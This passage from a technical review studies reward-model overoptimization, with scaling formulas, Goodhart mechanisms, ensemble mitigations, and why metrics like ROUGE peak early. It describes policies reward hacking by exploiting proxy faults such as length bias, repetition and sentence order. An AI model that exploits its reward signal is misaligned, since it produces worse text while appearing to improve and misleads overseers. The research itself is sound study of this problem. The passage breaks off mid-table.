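Both correlations are probably too low, because labelers agreed on only 68.6% of these pairs. If each labeler's judgment is quality plus independent noise, the correlations with quality itself are about 0.32 for ROUGE and 0.82 for the reward model. This correction raises both by the same factor, so ROUGE's gain is still about 40% of the reward model's at every N.

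The normal model therefore explains why ROUGE's curve is lower, but not why it declines, because multiplying a rising curve by a small positive number only makes it rise less steeply. The decline must have another cause among the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores.

### Measuring the curve with a gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured the shape of the curve for learned rewards. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold reward.

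With *d* for the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

*R* is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold reward. In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial slope and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. (This β is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty.) The normal model is the special case without a bend. $M_N$ is about 1.3*d* between N = 16 and N = 1,000, so α would be roughly 1.3ρ and β would be zero.

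Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. Their best-of-N formula has stronger support because they chose it after seeing data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training because its slope is infinite at *d* = 0.

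In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a pothole, which got a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

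### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies peaked higher and at a greater KL distance. In the best-of-N runs, α and β both changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, so only β differed.

More training data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer hardly did better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons brought an improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

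In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the position of the peak depended mainly on the proxy and less on policy size. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B policy because it started out better, yet quality peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. They tried only two policy sizes, though, and the result may not hold in translation, where Freitag and colleagues found that the same version of BLEURT improved the output of a larger model and worsened that of a smaller one.

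Each of these comparisons stays within one optimization method, because reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the text and to degrade it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also reached a higher gold reward at its peak. We therefore can't tell which proxy is more robust by comparing a peak at 6 nats under best-of-N with one at 60 nats under PPO.

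### Where the peak falls

The best-of-N formula gives the position of the peak directly. The slope of $\alpha d-\beta d^2$ is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which is zero at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

At twice that distance, $d=\alpha/\beta$, the whole gain has gone. (One chart caption in Gao and colleagues' paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by their own formula that is where the maximum lies.)

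The following examples show what α and β do. The N column comes from solving $\log N-(N-1)/N=d^{*2}$.

| α | β | d* | KL at the peak | N at the peak | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.56 | about 12 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.56 | about 12 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 0.63 |

The proxies in the top two rows have the same β, so they are equally exploitable, but one has half the signal of the other. The weaker proxy peaks at N = 12 instead of 1,400, and its peak is a quarter as high. By N = 1,400, it has lost everything it gained. Stiennon and colleagues reported the same pattern for ROUGE, which peaked sooner and lower than the learned reward.

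The bottom row shows why that match is limited evidence. This proxy's signal is just as weak, but it is half as exploitable, so its peak comes as late as the strongest proxy's. The timing of the peak depends on the ratio of α to β. A weak proxy peaks early only if its β isn't proportionally small, and we can infer little about ROUGE's β from its agreement with labelers.

All four rows are illustrations, not estimates. No known published study has fitted either formula to ROUGE or BLEU, so the values of α and β for these metrics are unknown.

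The nearest thing to such a fit is a method by Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They predict the start of the curve from existing human ratings, without optimizing anything. For gentle optimization that gradually shifts probability toward high-scoring outputs, they prove that the gain is approximately

$$A\sqrt{KL}+B\cdot KL$$

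This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. A is $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between proxy and quality, times the standard deviation of quality. B depends on how lopsided the joint distribution of proxy and quality is, and is zero if the two are jointly normal. If B is negative, the gain is starting to level off, but quality may or may not reach a peak.

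Choi and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries, using one rater's scores as the proxy for the others'. Including B cut the forecast's average error at a KL of 0.10 nats from 0.031 to 0.017 rating points. They also tried reward models and a GPT-4o judge as proxies, but not ROUGE or BLEU. Someone could estimate A and B for ROUGE from the same ratings, but that wouldn't locate the peak for ROUGE, because they checked their forecasts only up to 0.20 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches 0.19.

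For reinforcement learning, setting the slope of Gao and colleagues' formula to zero gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

The peak's position now depends exponentially on the ratio of α to β, so a modest improvement in the proxy can move the peak a long way.

Retraining can move it too. Gao and colleagues considered a developer who collects fresh comparisons and trains a new reward model *k* times along the way, each covering a distance of *d*/*k*. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

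$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

By this formula, the peak lies *k* times as far from the start and is *k* times as high. This is surely too optimistic for large *k*, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. But it gives a rough estimate of the benefit of retraining, which isn't possible with fixed metrics.

### What bends the curve down

Gao and colleagues relate α and β to two kinds of Goodhart effect. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy score is quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both are normal, then outputs with a score of *c* have an average quality of

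$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, ρ is 0.71, and half of any rise in the score is real while the rest is noise. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise keeps α low but can't produce a peak. This is the normal model again.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches outputs unlike those for which the proxy was reliable. Suppose longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data. The model may learn to reward length, even well past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to be mostly responsible for β, although they didn't test that separately. ROUGE has no training data, but people justify using it by its correlation with quality across ordinary summaries, and that correlation can also fail for extreme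 ones.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out exactly what a peak requires. Rank a model's outputs for a prompt by proxy score, from *u* = 0 for the lowest to *u* = 1 for the highest, and let *Q*(*u*) be the average quality at rank *u*. The expected quality under best-of-N is then

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

At N = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of outputs. The researchers prove that V can't have more turning points than Q, so quality can peak as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere. If the decline under ROUGE in the 2020 experiment is real, summaries near the top of the ROUGE ranking must therefore have been worse on average than some that ranked lower.

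The timing of a peak also indicates how widespread the problem is. Outputs scoring in the top fraction δ barely affect the result until N reaches about 1/δ, so a fault confined to the top thousandth of summaries would hardly show at N = 16. The earlier quality peaked under ROUGE, the larger the share of high-scoring summaries whose scores must have been misleading.

Q can turn down even when every score distribution is an ordinary bell curve. In Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, the outputs are answers that are either correct or incorrect. Correct ones have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and incorrect ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of incorrect ones vary more, accuracy rises with N at first and later falls toward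 zero. With few candidates, the higher average usually wins. With many, the top score is likely to come from the group with the wider spread. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

$$N^*=e^{g^2/2},\qquad g=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, N* is about 3,000. Halving the difference in averages to 0.5 lowers N* to about 7. The drop is so large because log N* depends on the square of a ratio, as the KL distance at the peak does in Gao and colleagues' formula, so a weaker signal makes the problem start much sooner in both cases. Summaries aren't simply right or wrong, but a metric would be vulnerable in the same way if it scored bad summaries less consistently than good ones.

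Under these conditions, optimizing a flawed proxy doesn't always make quality rise to a peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as possible shapes for the curve.

### How often real reward models turn down

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in a public collection of scored answers on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) presents selected cases in which accuracy falls at large N on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, three tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The findings are compatible, because Gui and colleagues couldn't test larger N with only 32 answers per prompt.

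In a separate test, Gui and colleagues had four reward models choose among 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a clear decline in accuracy. When the question was removed, accuracy with the Tulu reward model peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, then fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256.

The missing question can't be the whole cause of the decline. The decline nearly disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept the usual input format and only masked the question, and it didn't appear on an easier set of math problems. The unfamiliar input format probably contributed. The test is also only a partial parallel to ROUGE, which is computed without the post being summarized but does use a reference, which Tulu didn't have here.

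### Heavy tails, and scores between 0 and 1

Rare but very large errors in the proxy may also cause overoptimization. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as quality plus an error. They show that whether limiting the KL distance protects quality depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this decline is slower than any exponential decay.

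Suppose that errors have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/*t*³ of exceeding *t*. A policy could produce errors above 1,000 in one of every 1,000 outputs and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. Its average reward would rise by more than 1 point while average quality would hardly change, and its KL divergence from the original policy would be only about 0.013 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

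Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policies reach any average reward, however high, at almost zero KL distance from the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies needn't be any better than the starting model, a result they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy's quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

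Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that reward models have light tails. The reward model Starling 7B gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. They also used a search algorithm to find token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the Llama model, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

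If reward models have light tails, something other than heavy tails must explain the peak that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality aren't independent, because the features that earn an undeserved reward may also make the text worse. Gui and colleagues prove that this kind of dependence is enough to lower quality, even with light tails. If errors are normally distributed but vary most for low-quality outputs, best-of-N with a large N can do worse than picking an output at random.

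ROUGE and BLEU scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails, and a policy can't raise its average score much through a few outputs with huge rewards. Because no output can gain more than 1 point, a policy has to change at least a share *g* of its outputs to raise the average by *g*. By Pinsker's inequality, its KL divergence from the starting policy must then be at least 2*g*² nats, which is 0.02 nats for a gain of 0.1 and 0.5 nats for a gain of 0.5.

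A bounded score range rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but quality can still peak and then fall. The bound makes no difference to best-of-N, which depends only on how the candidates are ranked. ROUGE's bounded range therefore did not affect its early peak in the 2020 experiment.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

The same hump appears when a policy learns directly from comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. It tested three model sizes and seven strengths of KL control, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

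Win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. With loose KL control, most of the 6.9B models peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B models started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized at all. In direct alignment, the policy also takes the place of the reward model, so a larger policy is in effect a larger proxy too. This difference between model sizes therefore need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size doesn't move the peak.

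Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of their best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so although the data confirm the hump, they don't show which formula is right.

The policies exploited other weaknesses besides length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction that discouraged long summaries, the 2.8B models still overoptimized, and the correction may have made the problem worse.

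### Ensembles and newer reward models

Averaging or comparing the scores of several reward models can reduce the errors that best-of-N exploits. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A 7B reward model provided the gold reward, and N went up to 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats.

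Best-of-N showed no overoptimization with either the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, even with 25% of the comparisons deliberately mislabeled. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimization on the mislabeled data. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Under PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

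An ensemble can catch only the errors that its members don't share. All five models learned from the same comparisons, so a bias in those labels would probably have remained in the ensemble. ROUGE has no random seed, so computing it five times gives the same number. The closest equivalent is to combine different metrics, as Yan and colleagues did when they added BERTScore to BLEURT and the repeated hotel review disappeared.

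Changing the design of the reward model can also help. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built each reward from a small number of non-negative components to make the model rely less on superficial features. On a test in which the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a standard reward model. In a best-of-N test, the standard model overoptimized as KL grew, while the new model's reward stayed in line with the gold reward.

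The human evidence for this design is limited. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the policy trained on the new reward 51% of the time and the untrained model 31% of the time. The comparison didn't include a policy trained on a standard reward model, so it doesn't show how much the new design contributed.

Soft best-of-N also weakens selection by sampling from the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a trade-off for flawed proxies, in which each N has a best amount of randomness. The method could use ROUGE as easily as a reward model.

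### How much data a higher peak costs

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The theory models the task as using only comparisons to choose among outputs whose quality is normally distributed. More optimization helps until K is about as large as log M. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better outputs, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

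They tested the effect of M with a 70B gold reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward at any N up to 8,192. This peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain in that case.

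Growth this slow makes each further improvement expensive. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41%.

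## What in reference-based metrics makes them run out early?

Several causes probably combine, each explaining a different part of the pattern. A model already trained to imitate the references has little score left to gain, so its score flattens. The metrics also rank similar outputs poorly, which keeps the improvement small. For quality to fall, the metric must also prefer worse outputs. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing one thing at a time, but none of those tests covers the early fall under ROUGE.

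### A perfect score means copying the reference

Matching the reference perfectly only makes an output as good as the reference. An output that improves on the reference by adding a missing point or leaving out a mistake scores lower because it differs.

The references can be a low target. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries included the references, each article's first three sentences, and the output of T5, a language model trained to imitate the references.

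| Summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |

The first three sentences score higher than the references mostly because they are longer and cover more. A regression on length predicts that they would score 5.68 at 314 characters, still slightly above the references. T5's summaries also scored higher than the references, at the same length. If training on ROUGE brought T5 to a perfect score, its summaries would match the references and their quality would drop by 0.38 points.

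The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons to check that the labelers hadn't made a mistake. In 20 of them, the article's opening scored at least 3 points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. These flaws probably arose because the references were "highlights" from the news sites, often meant for readers who had already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves out the headlines.

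*SLiC-HF* (2023) argues that reference-based metrics can't measure improvement beyond the references. Its experiments used T5 models trained on OpenAI's human comparisons of Reddit summaries. A separate ranking model, trained on the same comparisons, estimated how often people would prefer each T5 model's summaries to the references.

| Model size | Training | ROUGE-L | Preferred to the reference |
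|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | Imitation | 26.8 | 45.0% |
| 770 million | Human feedback | 25.4 | 86.2% |
| 11 billion | Imitation | 28.4 | 62.3% |
| 11 billion | Human feedback | 26.6 | 96.1% |

Human feedback made the summaries much better while ROUGE-L fell. The preference rates are probably too high, since the ranking model also selected the training examples, but crowd workers saw an improvement too. They compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose the one from a smaller model trained on human feedback 73% of the time and the reference 13% of the time.

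The same table counts against a strict reading of the argument. Both models trained on human feedback beat the references, and the better of the two also has the higher ROUGE-L. So although the reference determines which output gets the best possible score, ROUGE can still reflect some improvement beyond the reference's quality.

The ceiling also poorly explains the early peak in the 2020 experiment. Labelers preferred the references even to summaries from a supervised model ten times as large as the one used there, so moving closer to the references should have helped. The ROUGE-trained summarizers of 2017 and 2019 also stayed far from a perfect score.

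The ceiling comes from treating the reference as the perfect answer, so a metric can use references without having it. PrefBERT compared answers with the same references as ROUGE-L, yet training on it improved the answers.

### Imitation has already won most of the score

Training a model to imitate the references makes their wording more probable, which also raises the overlap between its output and the references. By the time reinforcement learning starts, a reward based on overlap may have little left to add.

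Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* on three tasks: answering questions about a passage (NarrativeQA), describing a table in one sentence (ToTTo), and writing a sentence from a list of words (CommonGen). They trained T5 models by imitation, by PPO on a fixed metric, or by imitation followed by PPO. The metric for CommonGen was METEOR, another measure of word overlap.

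| Task | Metric | No training | PPO only | Imitation only | Imitation, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | ROUGE-L | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.537 | 0.544 |
| ToTTo | BLEU | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.443 | 0.439 |
| CommonGen | METEOR | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.319 |

Imitation alone produced 98% of the total gain on NarrativeQA, 92% on CommonGen and all of it on ToTTo. PPO added about 0.04 to the score on the training inputs in each task, but hardly any of that carried over to new inputs.

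On NarrativeQA, a model trained by imitation on 1% of the labeled inputs for 40% of the usual steps, then with PPO, reached 96% of the score it got after full imitation and PPO. The final score therefore depended little on how much imitation came first, as we would expect if both kinds of training were approaching the same limit.

Training a model to imitate reference texts can still leave room to raise a reference-based metric. On a dialogue task, imitation lowered METEOR from 0.190 to 0.180, while PPO raised it to 0.222. Many different replies can fit the same conversation, so learning from recorded replies may not help a model much in matching the next one. In translation, BLEU had much more room to rise when Feng and colleagues started from general language models that hadn't first imitated the reference translations.

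This cause explains why scores saturate, but it can't by itself explain why quality collapses. The summarizers of 2017 and 2019 had also learned by imitation first, and training them on ROUGE-L still raised their scores while their readability collapsed. The easiest ways to raise the score made the summaries worse.

Imitation might still make the peak come earlier. If it captures most of the useful overlap, the remaining differences in ROUGE between a model's outputs will be less closely related to quality. That would reduce α, the useful signal in the peak formula, without making the metric any less exploitable. This is a conjecture, because Razin and colleagues measured the metrics but didn't ask people to rate the text.

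### Close candidates are hard to rank

A bad summary usually misses the main names and facts, so it shares few words with the reference. Two good summaries both include them, so the difference in their scores may depend on which one happens to use the reference's wording. Word overlap could therefore distinguish bad text from fair text but fail to show which of two good texts is better.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested how well metrics rank summarization systems that score about the same, using two collections of human judgments that cover 16 and 25 systems. In the larger collection, the systems fall into groups about 5 ROUGE points apart, which makes many pairs easy to rank. For systems less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, the metric's ranking had almost no correlation with the human one. BERTScore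 also did much worse on close pairs. Recent papers typically reported improvements of about 0.5 points, so researchers typically use ROUGE to compare systems this close.

These results show that texts of similar quality are hard to rank, but not that good text is harder to rank than bad text. Peyrard (2019) argued that it is, after finding that metrics disagree with one another about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020). They generated hundreds of summaries for each news article and divided them into thirds by average score. The table shows how similarly two metrics ranked the summaries, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. MoverScore, like BERTScore, compares word vectors.

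| Pair of metrics | All summaries | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-1 and MoverScore | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Agreement drops within every third of the score range, and the top third isn't consistently the worst. Peyrard compared the full range with increasingly narrow ranges at the top, so the narrowing alone could have produced the trend.

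A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a metric has a correlation of *r* with quality, with equally large errors at every level. If we keep only outputs whose scores have *k* times the original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

$$r'=\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.3, it falls to 0.37, although the metric is no worse at the top than anywhere else.

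Bhandari and colleagues compared metrics only with one another, and two metrics can agree while both are wrong. Böhm and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that the summaries with the highest possible rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as the others. They defined a good summary as one whose average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was among the best two of five for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met this standard, compared with 56% for their learned reward.

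A narrow range of candidates is a problem for every proxy, since the candidates for one prompt usually come from the same model and resemble one another. Böhm and colleagues compared reference-based metrics with a learned reward on the same summaries, so their result is better evidence of a weakness specific to those metrics.

A metric that can't tell good candidates from better ones should make quality plateau. Quality falls only if the metric tends to favor the worse candidates. On summaries from the human-feedback policy, ROUGE did no better than chance at matching individual labelers, and it agreed with the combined vote of several labelers only 35% of the time. ROUGE may therefore favor the worse summaries, but with a standard error of 10.5 points, the 35% result could also be due to chance.

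### Similar scores slow training down

Reinforcement learning needs differences in reward. With *r* for an output's score and *V* for the average score on the prompt, the direction in which training moves the policy π is

$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

If every likely output gets the same score, *r* − *V* is zero and the policy doesn't change, even if a much better output exists. Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 that the size of the policy gradient is at most proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing σ by eight therefore lowers this limit to a quarter of its value.

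One experiment tested whether reinforcement learning stalls when all of a model's likely guesses get the same reward. It used image and text classification, where there are few enough possible answers to compute the gradient exactly. For 10% of the examples, the correct answer was set to one the model had learned to consider unlikely, so its likely guesses were all wrong and got the same reward. Reinforcement learning failed to solve these examples in a reasonable time, while imitation solved them quickly. Raising the reward for wrong guesses from −1 to 0.5 didn't help, which suggests that the problem was the lack of differences between rewards, not how low they were.

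On the three text tasks, the pretrained models' attempts all scored about equally badly, largely because the models often continued the input instead of doing the task. After some imitation training, the scores varied more and PPO worked better. Higher learning rates and more random sampling didn't have this effect. Flat scores therefore depend on what the model writes as well as on ROUGE or BLEU.

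In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the spread of a reward model's scores separately from their accuracy. They used a large reward model as the gold reward and made a second version that ranked all outputs in the same order but gave them more similar scores. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each version and on several less accurate reward models.

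The version whose scores were close together ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Early in training, using one of those less accurate models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, however, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. A larger spread in scores speeds up training, but accuracy matters more for how far training can go before quality suffers.

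Flat scores can't explain the ROUGE peak in the 2020 experiment, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates. If a proxy ranks them perfectly, best-of-N picks the best one, however close the scores are.

GRPO scales up small differences in reward, so flat scores may not explain the long-answer experiment either, although Li and colleagues suspected they did. ROUGE-L may have barely risen because many of those differences came from chance matches with the reference, from which the policy could learn nothing general. This remains a guess, because none of the 2025 experiments by Razin and colleagues used a fixed text metric.

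### Human labels, and labels on the policy's own outputs

Unlike a formula, a learned reward contains information about what people prefer, and developers can train and retrain it on the kind of text the policy writes. The evidence suggests that human judgments account for much of the advantage even without retraining.

Böhm and colleagues, for example, trained their reward on ratings of the references and the output of four other summarization systems. They never updated it while training the policy, and people still preferred the resulting summaries to those of the ROUGE-trained system. However, the policy could only choose sentences from the source text, so it couldn't move far from the kind of summary the reward was trained on.

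The T5 models in *SLiC-HF* could write freely, and they also did well with old comparisons, all of which came from OpenAI's project and covered other models' summaries. Crowd workers preferred the smaller T5 model's summaries to those of OpenAI's 6.7B human-feedback policy by 66% to 34%. But the T5 summaries were slightly longer, and the two models did about equally well after accounting for length.

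How the old labels are used seems to matter. When the T5 model trained directly on OpenAI's comparisons, its summaries kept getting longer and training didn't stabilize. Training was stable when the ranking model scored T5's own summaries instead. A learned reward can apply judgments of old outputs to new ones, at least while the new outputs are fairly similar to the old ones.

Razin and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of labels on the policy's own outputs. They trained five reward models on the same prompts, with all labels from the gold reward, and varied only the source of the outputs. For some prompts the pairs came from the policy before reinforcement learning, and for the rest they came from an existing dataset of other models' answers.

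| Prompts with the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

Accuracy on the policy's outputs rose from 8.7 to 16.0 points above chance when the reward models were trained on labels for those outputs instead of other models' outputs. The variance of the reward also doubled, so these reward models trained the policy faster. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' outputs tended to cause reward hacking.

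This is the closest available estimate of how the advantage divides, but it comes from simulated preferences and one policy. It also tests only whether the training data match the starting policy, so it doesn't cover retraining, which happens after optimization has changed what the policy writes.

Having some labels seems to matter more than how many there are. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, training on an eighth of the data would lower accuracy by a little over 3 points. ROUGE trailed the 1.3B reward model by 8 points on summaries from the supervised model of the same size, so a reward model trained on the smaller dataset should still have beaten ROUGE.

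Retraining should help most by letting a proxy be optimized for longer before the text stops improving, but accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't measure that. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a large benefit from retraining, but they didn't test that prediction. A fair test would compare a frozen reward model with a retrained one that had the same number of labels, and none of these studies makes that comparison.

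### Which causes can make quality fall?

The table shows what each cause could explain and how directly researchers have tested it.

| Cause | Score stops rising | Quality levels off low | Quality falls early | Test that changes one thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference counts as perfect | no | yes | only if the policy is already better than the references | none in these studies |
| Imitation has taken most of the gain | yes | yes | possibly, by weakening the useful signal | amount of imitation, measured by the metric alone |
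| The metric can't rank close candidates | no | yes | no | range of scores, but without human ratings |
| Scores are too similar | yes, in reinforcement learning | no, progress is just slow | no | spread of scores with the ranking unchanged |
| Nobody can correct the metric with labels | no | yes | yes, if it has exploitable faults | source of the labeled outputs, but not retraining |

For text quality to fall early, a metric most likely needs faults that optimization can exploit and developers can't train away. ROUGE has several possible faults of this kind, including a bias toward longer summaries. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, ROUGE scored the longer one higher 58.6% of the time, slightly more often than it scored the labeler's choice higher. On pairs from the 6.7B supervised model, the longer summary scored higher 60.2% of the time. The larger reward model had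 nearly the same length bias on the 6.7B pairs, at 60.3%, but agreed with labelers far more often than ROUGE did.

ROUGE is also largely insensitive to sentence order. When Stiennon and colleagues shuffled the first three sentences of a text, the larger reward model scored the original order higher 75.5% of the time. A policy trained on a metric that ignores order can raise its score by matching more words, even if the summary becomes less coherent.

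Repetition is another possible fault. Of the three sentence-copying systems Böhm and colleagues compared, the one with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the longest summaries and was the only one to repeat sentences. People rated its summaries with repeated sentences 1.2 out of 3 on average, well below its overall rating. Böhm and colleagues attribute its high ROUGE scores to length, since scores tend to rise with length between 50 and 110 tokens.

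These faults are plausible reasons for the decline in the 2020 experiment, but Stiennon and colleagues didn't report what was wrong with the summaries that ROUGE selected at large N. Those summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so length can't have hurt them as much as it hurt the news summaries.

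## When do fixed metrics keep up with learned rewards?

Fixed metrics have come closest to learned rewards when training started from a base model, which hasn't yet been tuned to follow instructions, and made a single pass through prompts the model answered badly. The strongest example is BLEUBERI (Chang et al., NeurIPS 2025), which uses GRPO with BLEU in place of the reward model. When other researchers used ordinary prompts or models that already followed instructions, learned rewards did clearly better.

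### BLEU agreed with chatbot users almost as often as reward models did

Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers generated references with language models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept 889 pairs after removing ties, very short or long texts, and prompts that some of these models refused to answer.

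| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
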